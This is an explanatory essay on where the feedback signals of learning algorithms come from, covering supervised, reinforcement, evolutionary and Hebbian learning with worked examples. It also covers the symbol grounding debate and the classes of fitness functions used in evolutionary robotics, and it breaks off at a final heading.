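# Feedback in learning algorithms: grounded in the environment or inherited from the designer

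## What a feedback signal is and two ways it can be called grounded

A learning algorithm changes a system in response to experience, so that the system later behaves differently in the same situation. Most learning algorithms use some measure of how the system is doing. A programmer who trains a network to recognise faces compares its answers with the right names, and one who trains a chess program counts wins and losses. These measures depend both on what actually happens and on the designer's choices. Someone had to decide that a win counts for plus one and a loss for minus one, because nothing on the chess board fixes those values. The dependence on what happens may still seem to tie the system to the world in a way that a hand-written program never is. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades over how much of what a trained system learns comes from the world, how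 much comes from its makers, and whether its internal states mean anything to the system itself.

The *agent* is the thing that acts and learns, and its *environment* is everything outside it that it interacts with. A *feedback signal* is any quantity, such as an error, a reward or a fitness score, that determines how a learning system changes. The *update rule* is the procedure that turns the signal (or, in one case below, a pattern of activity) into a change in the system. The *designer* is whoever chooses the signal, the sensors, the training environment or the update rule, and is often several people.

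### Four kinds of learning in one robot

Suppose a small wheeled robot is in a room with a lamp at one end. Half the room is light and half is dark. The robot has one light sensor, which reads 1 in the light and 0 in the dark, and it can either stay where it is or move to the other half.

In supervised learning the designer supplies the right answer for each training case. Suppose the robot has a single adjustable number, a weight w, and that its tendency to stay put is y = wx, where x is the sensor reading. The designer gives the lit half a target of t = 1, meaning "stay here". The error is the gap t − y, and a simple update rule called the delta rule changes the weight in proportion to it:

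Δw = η(t − y)x

Here η (eta) is a small number that controls how fast the robot learns. If w starts at 0.2 and η is 0.5, then y is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.6. On the next visit to the light, the error is 0.4 and the weight rises to 0.8, bringing the robot's output closer to the label. If the designer had written t = 0, the weight would have fallen starting with the first visit.

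A person need not supply the target each time. The designer could train the robot to predict its own next sensor reading, and the room would then determine the right answer at every step. But the designer would still have chosen prediction as the goal.

Supervised feedback specifies the correct response whatever the robot did. A reward only grades the action that the robot took, and the robot has to find out by trial whether another action would have done better. This is reinforcement learning, and the rule that assigns a number to what happens to the agent is the *reward function*. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of the field since 1989, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow in the long run if the robot takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects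 one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ is the robot's new situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action available there. The discount rate γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with every entry at zero. The robot is in the dark, moves, arrives in the light, and receives r = 1. Then

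Q(dark, move) ← 0 + 0.5(1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5

The next time it is in the dark, its estimate is 0.5 for moving and 0 for staying. If it picks the action with the higher estimate, it moves.

Suppose the designer changes one character in the program, so that arriving in the light yields r = −1. The robot starts in the same dark half, makes the same move and gets the same sensor reading. The update now gives −0.5, which leaves staying with the better estimate, so the robot stays the next time it is in the dark. It has learned the opposite behavior from the same events because the designer chose the signal's value, while the environment determined only when the signal came.

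More experience will not wash this difference out. Q-learning comes with a proof that its estimates converge on the true long-run values, under some conditions on the step size, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. For so small a room one can work those values out by hand. The robot receives r on each step that ends in the light and 0 on each step that ends in the dark:

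| Situation and action | Long-run value, r = 1 | Long-run value, r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, stay | 9 | 0 |
| Dark, move | 10 | −1 |
| Light, stay | 10 | −1 |
| Light, move | 9 | 0 |

The best course is to go to the light and stay there in the first column, and to go to the dark and stay there in the second. Both columns are correct. The convergence proof guarantees that the robot ends up with the right values for the combination of its room and its reward function, but it doesn't show whether the reward function was a good one to write.

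Evolutionary algorithms apply their signal to a population, and no single robot in it has to learn anything. The designer builds many controllers, runs each one, scores it, and breeds the next generation from copies of the better ones with small random changes. The rule that decides which candidates reproduce, and how much, is the *fitness function*. Let fitness f be the number of steps, out of 100, that end in the light, and start each robot in the dark. A controller that moves when dark and stays when light scores 100. One that always moves goes back and forth and scores 50. One that always stays scores 0. Under one common scheme a controller's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness:

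p = f / (sum of all the f's)

The three chances are then two thirds, one third and zero. Scoring darkness instead, as 100 − f, swaps the first and last.

Fitness is a blunter signal than reward in that it comes once, at the end of a run, and credits the whole controller, including parts that played no role. For example, the robot that always stays never sees the lit half. When the designer scores darkness, this robot passes its rule for what to do in the light to its offspring, even though the rule never affected its fitness.

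The fourth kind of learning uses no grade at all. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active together. In its simplest form the rule is

Δw = ηxy

where x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell. With η = 0.1, x = 1 and y = 0.5, the weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If x is the robot's light sensor and y is the unit that keeps it in place, then a robot that happens to be staying put in the light becomes a little more inclined to stay put in the light. Nobody has told it that this is good. There is no r in the formula whose sign the designer could flip.

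In *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, Frémaux and Gerstner (2016) class Hebbian learning as unsupervised because it doesn't take into account whether a change in a connection is useful. They argue that such a rule can fit a system to the statistics of its surroundings but leaves out reward, success and punishment by design. Their example is an animal at the junction of a T-shaped maze. Cells that represent the place and cells that represent "turn left" fire together, so Hebb's rule strengthens the link between them whether or not there is food on the left.

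The remedy is to add a third factor to the product, so that Δw = ηMxy. If M is +1 when the animal finds food and −1 when it doesn't, the numbers above give +0.05 and −0.05, so the rule again has a signal that someone could reverse. Frémaux and Gerstner suggest that chemicals such as dopamine may provide this factor in the brain, with a signal close to "reward minus expected reward".

According to a later review, *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a product of three terms is a three-factor rule only if the third term carries information about how the network as a whole is performing. That term can be a single number tied to reward or surprise and broadcast everywhere, or an error specific to one cell. The review mentions the Urbanczik-Senn rule, which is plain Hebbian learning in an unsupervised setting and a three-factor rule in a supervised one, with the same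 equation in both. So to tell whether a quantity in a formula is feedback about performance, one has to know where the quantity comes from as well as the formula itself.

### World-dependent feedback and supplied standards

The claim that the robot's learning is "grounded in its environment" could mean two quite different things, and each calls for a separate experiment.

If someone unplugs the lamp without changing the program, the robot stops receiving the reward for reaching the light, and its estimates drift away from what they were. This shows that the robot has *world-dependent feedback*, meaning that what happens outside the agent determines the signal's value each time. A robot that received +1 on every tenth step, wherever it was, would not have world-dependent feedback.

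If the designer instead leaves the lamp alone and edits the reward function, what counts as success for the robot changes completely. This shows that the robot works to a *supplied standard*, a criterion of success that someone other than the agent chose. A robot with its own standard presumably could not be revised in this way, or the revision would at least conflict with that standard.

The light-seeking robot passes the first test, but its standard is supplied from outside. In most of the feedback that engineers use, the signal likewise depends on the world at every step while the standard behind it comes entirely from outside the agent. If a system learns from real events in a real room, with nobody standing by to correct it, that is evidence that its signal depends on the world, but it does not by itself show where the standard came from.

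Some of the confusion comes from reinforcement learning's vocabulary, in which the reward comes "from the environment". Researchers in that field count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes the robot's motors and sensors and the code that calculates its reward, even though they are all inside the robot's casing. The convention makes sense for engineering, since an agent that could rewrite its own reward would have no task left. But it groups the lamp with the designer's reward code, and the question here requires distinguishing between them.

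Some cases are harder to classify. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a network that has learned to recognise apples and is then shown a banana. Its failure to recognise the banana triggers a novelty signal, which allows the connections active at that moment to change, so that the network stores the new pattern. No one evaluates the network's response. The signal comes from a mismatch between the world and what this particular network has already learned, so it seems closer to a standard of the network's own than a reward for reaching the light is. In an artificial network, however, a designer still decided that novelty would allow connections to change.

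Animals raise a different difficulty. A rat's hunger makes some outcomes count as good for it. Natural selection, which isn't "someone", produced that hunger, but the rat did not choose it either. So the absence of a designer does not settle whether a standard is the system's own, and we need a further argument to say what would.

### The symbol grounding problem

A parallel question, about meaning rather than success, is older in the philosophical literature than the arguments about reward. The robot's program has a variable that its programmer named "light". Does that variable mean *light* to the robot, or only to the programmer?

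Stevan Harnad gave the question its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system, a set of physical tokens that explicit rules combine purely by their shape and that people can systematically interpret as being about something. Computer programs are the standard example. Harnad objected that the interpretation comes from the people who use the system. The *symbol grounding problem* is how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not only for its users.

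He built on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagined himself following a program's rules for manipulating Chinese characters well enough that his replies pass for a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that if carrying out the program doesn't give him any understanding, it doesn't give the computer any either.

Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. For someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone, looking up one string of marks leads only to more marks, never to what they mean. Harnad thought this task was very hard but possible, because codebreakers do something like it by drawing on a language they already have and on what they know of the world. He thought it was impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and that a machine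 with nothing but symbols is in that position.

The example illustrates a contrast between two kinds of content, or meaning. *Intrinsic content* is meaning that a state has for the system itself, without an outside interpreter. *Derived content* is meaning that a state has only because someone else interprets the state or assigns it that meaning. For instance, the words in a book have derived content because their meaning comes from how readers interpret them.

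Harnad did not think that connecting a machine to the world, for example through a camera, is enough by itself to give its symbols meaning. A camera image has a direct causal link to the thing in front of the lens, and we can take it to stand for that thing, but he held that this meaning is derivative too. Defenders of the symbolic theory held that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that working out the right way is nearly the same as explaining cognition. If he is right, the robot's light sensor does not settle whether the variable "light" means light to the robot. The variable clearly depends on light, because disconnecting the sensor changes the robot's behaviour, whereas renaming the variable "dark" throughout the program does not.

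Feedback is central to Harnad's proposed solution. The system first forms analogue copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the eye. A neural network then uses these copies, paired with feedback about their names, to learn which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The name "horse" is then grounded in an ability to pick out horses. Further symbols can inherit this grounding. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. Harnad proposed two tests for the finished system. It must qualify as a symbol system in the formal sense, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He argued that if it passes both, its meanings are intrinsic to it, though he granted that this does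 not guarantee subjective meaning.

Someone has to supply the names in that scheme. Whoever pairs the image of a horse with the word "horse" already knows which animals are horses, much as the person who wrote r = 1 had already decided that light was the thing to seek. Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) that such help disqualifies a solution, because a system has grounded its own symbols only if no meanings were built into it or supplied from outside.

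## The argument that trained systems borrow their meanings from their designers

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts to solve the symbol grounding problem and concluded that all eight of the strategies they looked at fail for the same reason. Somewhere in each one, a person gives the machine meanings that it needed to work out for itself. They call their test the *zero semantic commitment condition*, or Z condition. It has three clauses:

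- (a) No innatism: the agent may not start out with semantic resources already installed.
- (b) No externalism: nobody who already understands the meanings may load semantic resources into the agent from outside.
- (c) The agent may have other capacities and resources of its own. The list includes computational, syntactical, procedural, perceptual and educational ones, which the agent uses through its algorithms, sensors and motors.

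A semantic resource is something that already carries meaning. A robot with a camera and a learning rule satisfies the condition so far. A robot whose memory already pairs the word "horse" with pictures of horses violates clause (a), and one whose trainer says "horse" whenever a horse walks past violates clause (b). Taddeo and Floridi give no general rule for harder cases, and much of the dispute is about those.

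The condition concerns autonomy, so a system can perform very well and still fail it. Taddeo and Floridi grant that the systems they criticise may work once someone builds them, and that an engineer could somehow ground a robot's symbols. They ask whether the robot could ground them alone and from scratch. Borstner and Šetar (2022), in *Non-Stupidity Condition and Pragmatics in Artificial Intelligence*, say that the condition has severely restricted attempts at a solution, though mostly justifiably.

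### The argument in steps

The review proceeds case by case and never sets the argument out in general form. In general form it comes to something like this:

1. A system's symbols have intrinsic content only if the system gave them that content without semantic resources that somebody installed or supplied.
2. Experience alone does not determine how a system should sort it. The system also needs something that makes some groupings or actions count as better than others, such as labels, rewards, a fitness function or a built-in bias.
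3. In every system proposed so far, a designer chose that extra ingredient, and relied on meanings the designer already had in order to choose it.
4. An ingredient that a designer chose in this way is a semantic resource, so clause (c) does not cover it.
5. Therefore the symbols of every system proposed so far have only derived content.

The premise that experience alone does not determine a system's categories is probably the safest of the four. Taddeo and Floridi take it partly from Mayo, whose 2003 proposal is one of the eight they review. Mayo noted that sensor data are continuous, so there are effectively infinitely many ways to divide them into categories. A robot in a field could group what it sees by colour, height, number of legs, or position relative to a fence. Mayo proposed selecting the categories that are useful for the robot's task. Taddeo and Floridi replied that the robot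 would then need to understand what things are for, and that it did not develop this understanding by itself.

### Labels and built-in biases

To test Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine an agent called PERC. It has a video camera and neural networks, starts with no meanings, and has to form a category such as "quadruped animal". If its networks learn by supervised training, the grounding comes from outside the agent, because somebody selects the training images and keeps correcting the networks' answers.

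In 2000, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad published a simulation of a network with 49 input units that served as a retina, six more for words, and five hidden units between input and output. The retina received circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions. The network learned first to sort the shapes and then to name them. Finally, it learned new words by seeing them combined with names it already had, for example that a square is symmetric. The new words inherited their grounding from the old ones, much as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". Taddeo and Floridi object to the first step, the sorting, because a trainer who already knew the shapes decided which way of sorting them was correct.

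The reviewers doubt that it would help to let one particular horse stand for all horses, as a defender of Harnad might propose, so that PERC doesn't need a general category. Someone still has to group the horses and pick the one that represents the rest. PERC also has no basis for deciding that this horse represents the others by having four legs rather than by being white.

PERC could also use unsupervised networks, which look for structure in the images without being given right answers. Taddeo and Floridi object that these networks need built-in biases and feature detectors, which a person chooses, and that a person must afterwards check whether the groups the network found make sense. The second objection seems weak, because the network's connections would be exactly the same without the check, so its content can't have come from it.

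The complaint about biases is more serious, and it extends to Hebbian learning, which the review does not discuss. In the room with the lamp, the formula Δw = ηxy contains no label or grade for what the robot does. But a designer connected the light sensor to the unit that keeps the robot in place. If the designer had connected a microphone there instead, the same rule would have linked staying put to noise. This wiring is much less clearly a semantic resource than the labels were, because clause (c) allows sensors and procedures.

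### Rewards and fitness functions

Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist, proposed in 2000 that an agent's representations stand for the ways it can use things to reach its goals. His system CLARION learns by trial and error which actions work at its lower level, and turns successful behaviour into explicit rules at its upper level. CLARION has four layers of neural networks. The first three calculate values for the available actions, and the fourth compares these values, chooses an action and extracts a rule that the system can use in other situations.

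CLARION gets its action values from Q-learning, and Taddeo and Floridi think this shows conclusively that its meanings come from the programmer, who decided on the task, the goal, what counts as success or failure, and the rewards and punishments. In their words, "the semantical commitment could not be more explicit." Sun argued that the lower level has a kind of intentionality, or directedness toward things, that comes directly from the agent's interaction with the world and doesn't need representations. But he also said that innate biases and built-in constraints guide learning at this level. Taddeo and Floridi reply that innate biases violate clause (a), and that if the directedness comes from somewhere else, Sun has not explained how it arises.

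They also say that Q-learning needs a limited number of states and actions, and that Go is already too complex for it. This remark is out of date, since programs that combine reinforcement learning with neural networks have beaten the best human players at Go since 2016. The argument does not depend on it, though, because a person still decided that the program should try to win.

Sun suggested that evolution might supply what CLARION lacks, and that genetic algorithms could stand in for evolution. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer then takes the place of natural selection, because she chooses the candidate agents and their environment and writes the fitness formula that ranks them. They imagine a formula that favours agents running CLARION's learning algorithm. After enough generations, it might produce a whole population that fits Sun's description of intentional agents, but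 only because the programmer had aimed at that result. Taddeo and Floridi limit this conclusion to artificial evolution as Sun presents it, and do not consider simulations in which agents survive and reproduce without a fitness formula.

### A robot without labels or rewards

The most difficult case for the argument is a robot that receives no labels, no rewards and no fitness score. In *Concepts from Time Series*, Rosenstein and Cohen (1998) described how an agent could extract categories from its own stream of sensor readings. In an example Taddeo and Floridi adapt from this work, a robot called ROS measures its distance to an object at regular intervals. If it reads 2,000 millimetres at one moment and 2,015 at the next, it is moving away.

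The technique treats a short run of readings as the coordinates of a point, so that similar stretches of experience end up close together. For instance, the point for the run 2,000, 2,015, 2,030 is about 9 millimetres from the point for 2,005, 2,020, 2,035, but about 67 millimetres from the point for 2,000, 1,985, 1,970, a run the robot would record if it were approaching. An algorithm then groups nearby points into clusters. Rosenstein and Cohen obtained six typical patterns, with names such as "chase", "contact" and "escape", from 100 simulated encounters between agents that pursued or avoided each other. A pattern's meaning for the agent lies in the predictions it allows. When a new encounter starts like earlier chases, the agent can expect it to end as they did.

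Taddeo and Floridi object that the coordinate system, the plotting procedure and its conventions come from the programmer, and that reading the data as positions in such a system is already a semantic step. This seems to stretch the word "semantic" a long way. If the programmer switched from millimetres to inches, all the distances between points would shrink by the same factor, and each cluster would contain the same encounters as long as the threshold for "nearby" shrank by that factor too. Some other choices do affect the categories. If the programmer made the latest reading count ten times as much as the rest, the robot would group encounters mostly by how far apart the agents ended up. But this is still a decision about how to compare readings, and it doesn't pair any cluster with chasing. The English names supplied by the researchers do, but the robot would make the same predictions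 without them.

The researchers in this group also worked with a different idea of meaning. *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot* (Cohen and Beal, 1999) describes functionalism as the view that a system understands its inputs to the extent that it produces the right outputs. A functionalist would say that a robot understands its sensors if it avoids bumping into walls. *Robot Baby 2001*, by Cohen, Oates and colleagues, adopts a functional notion of meaning as the appropriate one for programs to learn, and claims that programs can learn meaningful representations, even though engineers almost always design such representations. Someone who holds this view of meaning has no reason to accept the first premise, because the output matters and not who helped produce it. They would still have to explain what makes an output right, and for most robots the right output is the one the engineer wanted.

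### Does a procedure supply a meaning?

The fourth premise is that an ingredient chosen by a designer is a semantic resource. Taddeo and Floridi apply this very broadly. Another of the eight strategies they review is Billard and Dautenhahn's 1999 experiment, in which one simulated agent taught eight others words for coloured patches and their locations. The teacher knew the whole vocabulary from the start, which plainly breaks the Z condition. But Taddeo and Floridi also count the learners' associative memory as a semantic resource, on the grounds that its designers simply assumed it. An associative memory records which signals occur together, so it seems to be a procedural resource, which clause (c) allows.

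One way to test whether feedback carries the designer's meanings is to change the designer's choice, keep the world the same, and check which of the system's states come to correspond to different things. A trainer who says "mule" whenever a horse appears will end up with a robot that calls horses mules. The label determines which animals the robot applies the name to, so it seems to carry a meaning. Reversing the sign of the reward in the room with the lamp changes what the robot seeks, but its sensor states still track the same two halves of the room. By this test, a reward supplies a goal, but the test doesn't settle whether a goal is a semantic resource.

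Taddeo and Floridi would presumably say that it is, because they describe CLARION's rewards as the condition that lets the system give meaning to its symbols. But something can be a condition for meaning without carrying any meaning. CLARION also needs some input from the world to give its symbols meaning, and clause (c) allows sensors.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, makes a similar point about goals. He thinks that a system has to be directed toward something before it can have a semantics, but that this is not enough, since plants and protozoa have goals and don't mean anything by them. So giving an agent a goal doesn't necessarily give it meanings. He also observes that even a purely formal system has norms, since some strings of symbols are well formed and others aren't. This makes it hard to say that every supplied standard of correctness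 is semantic, and clause (c) expressly permits syntactical resources.

So the fourth premise looks true of labels, doubtful for rewards and fitness functions, and probably false of coordinate systems. Sun is in a worse position than this suggests, though, because on his theory a representation stands for what the agent can use a thing for, given its goals. If the goals come from the programmer, so does the content that depends on them. Someone who thinks that a state's content depends on what it reliably tracks could accept that the robot's goals are borrowed but deny that this makes its content borrowed.

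### Content in the eye of the observer

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had made a related charge years before the review. They wrote in a 1992 article, which Taddeo and Floridi quote with approval, that any content we ascribe to a network is "parasitic on the meanings in the head of the observer".

Christiansen and Chater (1993) argued in *Symbol Grounding* that the programmer usually prepares a network's inputs in advance, and that the network's internal states reflect only the structure of those inputs, whatever the inputs stand for. Suppose a network receives three numbers for each animal, which record whether it has four legs, has stripes and eats grass, and it learns to output 1 for zebras. The same numbers could record whether a car has four doors, a sunroof and a diesel engine. The network would then detect a type of car without any change to its connections.

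In 1993 they could add that few experiments had used raw sensory data, and that those few had usually failed. Networks now routinely learn from unprocessed images and sound, and a network that gets its input from a camera pointed at zebras is harder to reinterpret as being about diesel engines. But Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the problem remains unsolved for systems that represent things as vectors, or lists of numbers. He describes the trouble as a merry-go-round on which a state that supposedly carries information about cats connects to the description of cats but never to a cat.

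Christiansen and Chater had a second argument, which applies even when the feedback is perfect. Suppose a network is trained on a thousand examples to recognize people, and it gets the right answer every time during training. If the examples included no person-shaped patterns of shadows, they fit the concept "person or person-shaped pattern of shadows" as well as they fit the concept "person". Which concept the network has learned depends on how it responds to new cases. If it later responds to such a shadow as it does to a person, we would like to say that it has the concept of a person and made a mistake. But if a concept is whatever the network's state correlates with, we have to say that it had the broader concept all along and made no mistake.

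Counting only the network's responses in good conditions doesn't help identify its concept, because one must already know the concept to say which conditions are good. Daylight is good for telling people from shadows, but a detector of people *or* shadows works best at night.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, agreed with most of this as a criticism of networks on their own. He went further, saying that when a network's inputs are symbols, a correlation between them and its internal states only connects one set of symbols with another. But he had never proposed a network on its own, and in his design any other mechanism that learns to pick out the right features could replace the network. He also thought the possibility of reinterpretation was irrelevant, because even if a set of symbols provably had only one possible interpretation, that interpretation would still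 come from outside the system.

He imagined a robot that could do everything a person can, in conversation and in the physical world, so that nobody could tell its abilities from ours. He relied on the robot's interactions with objects. It would go on picking out cats when it produced the symbol CAT, whether or not anyone took CAT to mean "cat".

This is a good answer to the charge that a system's content depends on its *observers*, but it is less useful against the charge that the content comes from its *designers*. If a trainer teaches a robot to recognise cats and then leaves, the robot will also keep picking out cats with nobody there to interpret it, but the trainer still decided what it would call a cat. Taddeo and Floridi quote the complaint about observers to support their own complaint about designers, but the two are independent.

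Harnad also conceded in 1993 that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that even a robot with all our abilities might have no intrinsic meanings, though he was betting that it would. Prem (1995), in *Dynamic symbol grounding state construction and the problem of teleology*, likewise took Harnad's proposal to aim at a correlation between symbols and things, and thought that symbol grounding could not account for original intentionality because that involves consciousness. Taddeo and Floridi respond that if Harnad's reply works, his proposal is too general to be of much interest, and that if the proposal is about meaning, the objection applies to it in full.

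In the same reply, Harnad gives an example of feedback without a teacher. He imagines a world where the only food is mushrooms of two similar-looking kinds, one edible and one mildly poisonous. You eat some, get sick from a few, and start to call those "toadstools". If you are too careful, you go hungry while a friend eats what you refused. These consequences train the networks in your head to tell the two kinds apart. He adds that the features you rely on may fail in a new area, and you would then have to revise them.

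The example doesn't fully answer the argument about shadows. You learn from getting sick that you shouldn't have eaten that mushroom, but not whether your category is "poisonous" or only "poisonous around here". Harnad set such questions aside because he wanted to explain how people sort things, not what the things really are. The example does remove the person who knows the answers in advance, so clause (b) no longer applies. But it still relies on a body that needs food and that poison can harm, and you were born with that. Harnad also allowed for innate feature detectors shaped by evolution, perhaps including one for stripes. If such needs and detectors count as semantic resources, they violate clause (a).

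### Whether animals pass the test

Müller objects that the Z condition is too strong. He describes an animal that is trying to find food and shelter and might, with others of its species, develop symbols for the things they care about. No single animal would do this from nothing within its lifetime. It would take many generations, with each animal inheriting part of what it needed. He thinks the interesting question is how a species could come to have a semantics, and that the Z condition appears to rule out any answer because evolution works through what is innate.

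Taddeo and Floridi do treat people differently from machines. One of their cases is Kismet, a robotic head from MIT. A trainer shows it a green object, says "green", hides the object, and brings it back if the robot looks for it and makes a sound close enough to the word. Varshavskaya, who ran the experiments, modelled the procedure on how children learn to talk. Taddeo and Floridi reply that we can rightly assume an inborn readiness for language, an existing language and a community of speakers in the child's case, but none of these in Kismet's. But a child whose mother says "green" gets the same sort of help as the robot, and also has the inborn readiness that clause (a) would forbid.

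There is no double standard if the Z condition is a rule about explanations, under which anyone who wants to explain how meaning first arises must not assume it at the start. This rule is hard to dispute, and it makes sense of the exception for children, since a parent teaching a child isn't trying to explain where meaning comes from. But on this reading, the argument doesn't show that CLARION's states have only derived content. Sun may have failed to explain the origin of meaning, but the states could still have content of their own, just as a candle lit from another is burning even though lighting it doesn't explain how fire begins.

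The conclusion follows if the condition is a rule about *systems*, so that any system that had semantic help has only borrowed meanings. But then children, who also had such help, would have only borrowed meanings too. No intrinsic content would be left to contrast with the derived kind, except perhaps in whatever creature first meant something.

One possible reply is that the source of the help matters. A programmer understands things and natural selection doesn't, and clause (b) is specifically about suppliers who already understand. Taddeo and Floridi may have something like this in mind, because they include an evolutionary approach among the features that a successful solution will probably need. But they would have to soften clause (a), which forbids inborn semantic resources regardless of their origin. They would also have to accept that two agents could have the same wiring, goals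 and experiences from their first day, and yet only one of them would have meanings of its own. Some philosophers hold that a state's content depends on its history of selection in this way, but the 2005 review does not argue for that view.

Müller prefers a different question. He separates an easy problem, how to explain and reproduce the abilities that meaning gives us, from a hard one, how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. He recommends working on the easy problem, where help from a designer is acceptable as long as the resulting machine can do what creatures with meanings can do.

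## Fitness written as a formula and fitness left to survival

When Taddeo and Floridi objected to artificial evolution, they had in mind a programmer who writes a fitness formula and ranks the agents by it. Some formulas specify almost exactly how an agent should behave, while others measure only whether it succeeded. A few simulations have no formula. If the designer's contribution could be removed entirely, evolved agents might have a standard that nobody supplied.

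### From scores to offspring

In *Artificial Evolution*, Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) describe the genetic algorithm, the usual way of scoring and breeding candidates. A string of symbols encodes each candidate, such as the wiring of a robot's controller. The program picks pairs of parents, swaps sections between their strings, and usually changes a few symbols at random. Once there are enough offspring, they replace the old population.

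Which controllers reproduce depends on the selection rule as well as the scores. In the room with the lamp, the three controllers reproduced in proportion to their scores of 100, 50 and 0. If the designer adds 100 points to every score, their chances of reproducing change from two thirds, one third and zero to four ninths, three ninths and two ninths. The worst controller can now reproduce, although no robot has behaved differently. Other selection rules use only the ranking. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, let the best 20 of 100 controllers make five copies each. Under this rule, adding 100 points to every score would not change which controllers reproduce.

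### Seven kinds of fitness formula

Evolutionary robotics uses such algorithms to produce robot controllers. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the field's fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know beforehand about how to do the task.

| Class | Designer's prior knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Minimise the gap between the controller's outputs and known right outputs |
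| Behavioural | High | f = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − s) |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | F₁ = sum of distances from the far wall; later F₂ = −(sum of distances to the target) |
| Tailored | Moderate | F = time at the goal / total time |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | F = time allowed − time taken, in harder and harder settings |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Prey: F = t/T; predator: F = 1 − t/T |
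| Aggregate | Very low | F = distance travelled |

The behavioural formula comes from a 1996 experiment by Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, who evolved a wheeled robot 5 centimetres across to drive around a looped maze without hitting the walls. V is the average speed of its two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and s is the highest reading on its infrared sensors, which rises as the robot gets close to a wall. If all three range from 0 to 1, a robot with both wheels at 0.8 and a sensor reading of 0.1 scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it drives just as fast beside a wall, where s is 0.9, it scores 0.08. The computer averages these values over the trial.

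Each factor assumes something about good driving. Without V, a robot could get a perfect score by parking in the middle of the corridor, so the designers had to decide that the task included moving. Without the straightness factor, it could score well by driving in fast, tight circles in an open spot. That factor assumes good routes are mostly straight, which suits a corridor better than a cluttered room. The last factor assumes being near a wall is bad, so it would be a poor choice for a robot that had to squeeze through a doorway.

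Even the square root is the designer's choice. In a similar experiment, Henrik Lund and Orazio Miglino squared the difference between the wheel speeds instead. If one wheel turns at 0.80 and the other at 0.76, the square root lowers the score by 20 percent, while the square lowers it by less than 0.2 percent. Nothing about mazes determines which is right, and both experiments produced robots that could do the task.

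A functional incremental formula changes as the robots improve. At the University of Sussex, researchers hung a camera from a movable frame and evolved a controller to approach a white wall, then a target on it, and finally a triangle while keeping away from a rectangle. For the last stage they used

F₃ = sum of [c₁(D₁ − d₁) − c₂(D₂ − d₂)]

D₁ and D₂ are the starting distances from the triangle and the rectangle, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances at each of 20 moments in the trial. The constants c₁ and c₂, which the researchers found by experiment, set how much approaching the triangle counts relative to approaching the rectangle. The researchers had to know what to reward and that approaching any target was a useful step toward telling two targets apart.

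Floreano and Urzelai's own experiment used a tailored formula. Their robot started in an arena with the lamp off. If it drove over a black patch at one end, the lamp at the other end came on, and the robot then earned a point for each time step (a tenth of a second) it spent in the grey area under the lamp. Its score was its points divided by 500, the number of time steps in a trial. The formula gives no points for driving over the black patch, but a robot earns nothing under the lamp until the lamp is on.

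With a competitive formula, the difficulty can change while the formula stays the same. In the predator and prey example, t is the moment when the predator catches the prey and T is the length of the trial. As the predators get faster, a prey robot that used to score well starts to score badly.

Aggregate formulas leave the most for the environment to determine. One group evolved a small indoor blimp using only its speed as fitness. They included no penalty for touching walls, but a blimp that runs into a wall slows down, so collisions still lowered the score. Nelson and colleagues argue that when two set-ups produce similar abilities, the one with the aggregate formula has drawn more information from the environment. This seems right, and it shows that the designer's contribution varies even when fitness is a written formula.

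Aggregate formulas run into trouble at the start, which researchers call the bootstrap problem. If the task is to carry pegs out of an arena, a population of random controllers will probably all score zero, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting among them. Stefano Nolfi got around this with an elaborate scoring procedure that, according to Nelson and colleagues, allowed only one overall solution, which was to wander, find a peg, pick it up, go to the edge and drop it. Nakamura evolved almost the same behaviour in simulation by scoring only how quickly the robot finished, but his robots began their training already holding the peg. Later they started with it right in front of them, and they had to search for it only in the last stage.

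Nakamura's formula contains much less knowledge than Nolfi's. Much of the missing knowledge is in his training schedule, which breaks the task into the same parts and trains them in reverse order. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also contribute knowledge through sensors, environments and starting conditions, but they rank only the formulas, so a low place in their table doesn't show that the designer contributed little overall.

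### Fitness Space

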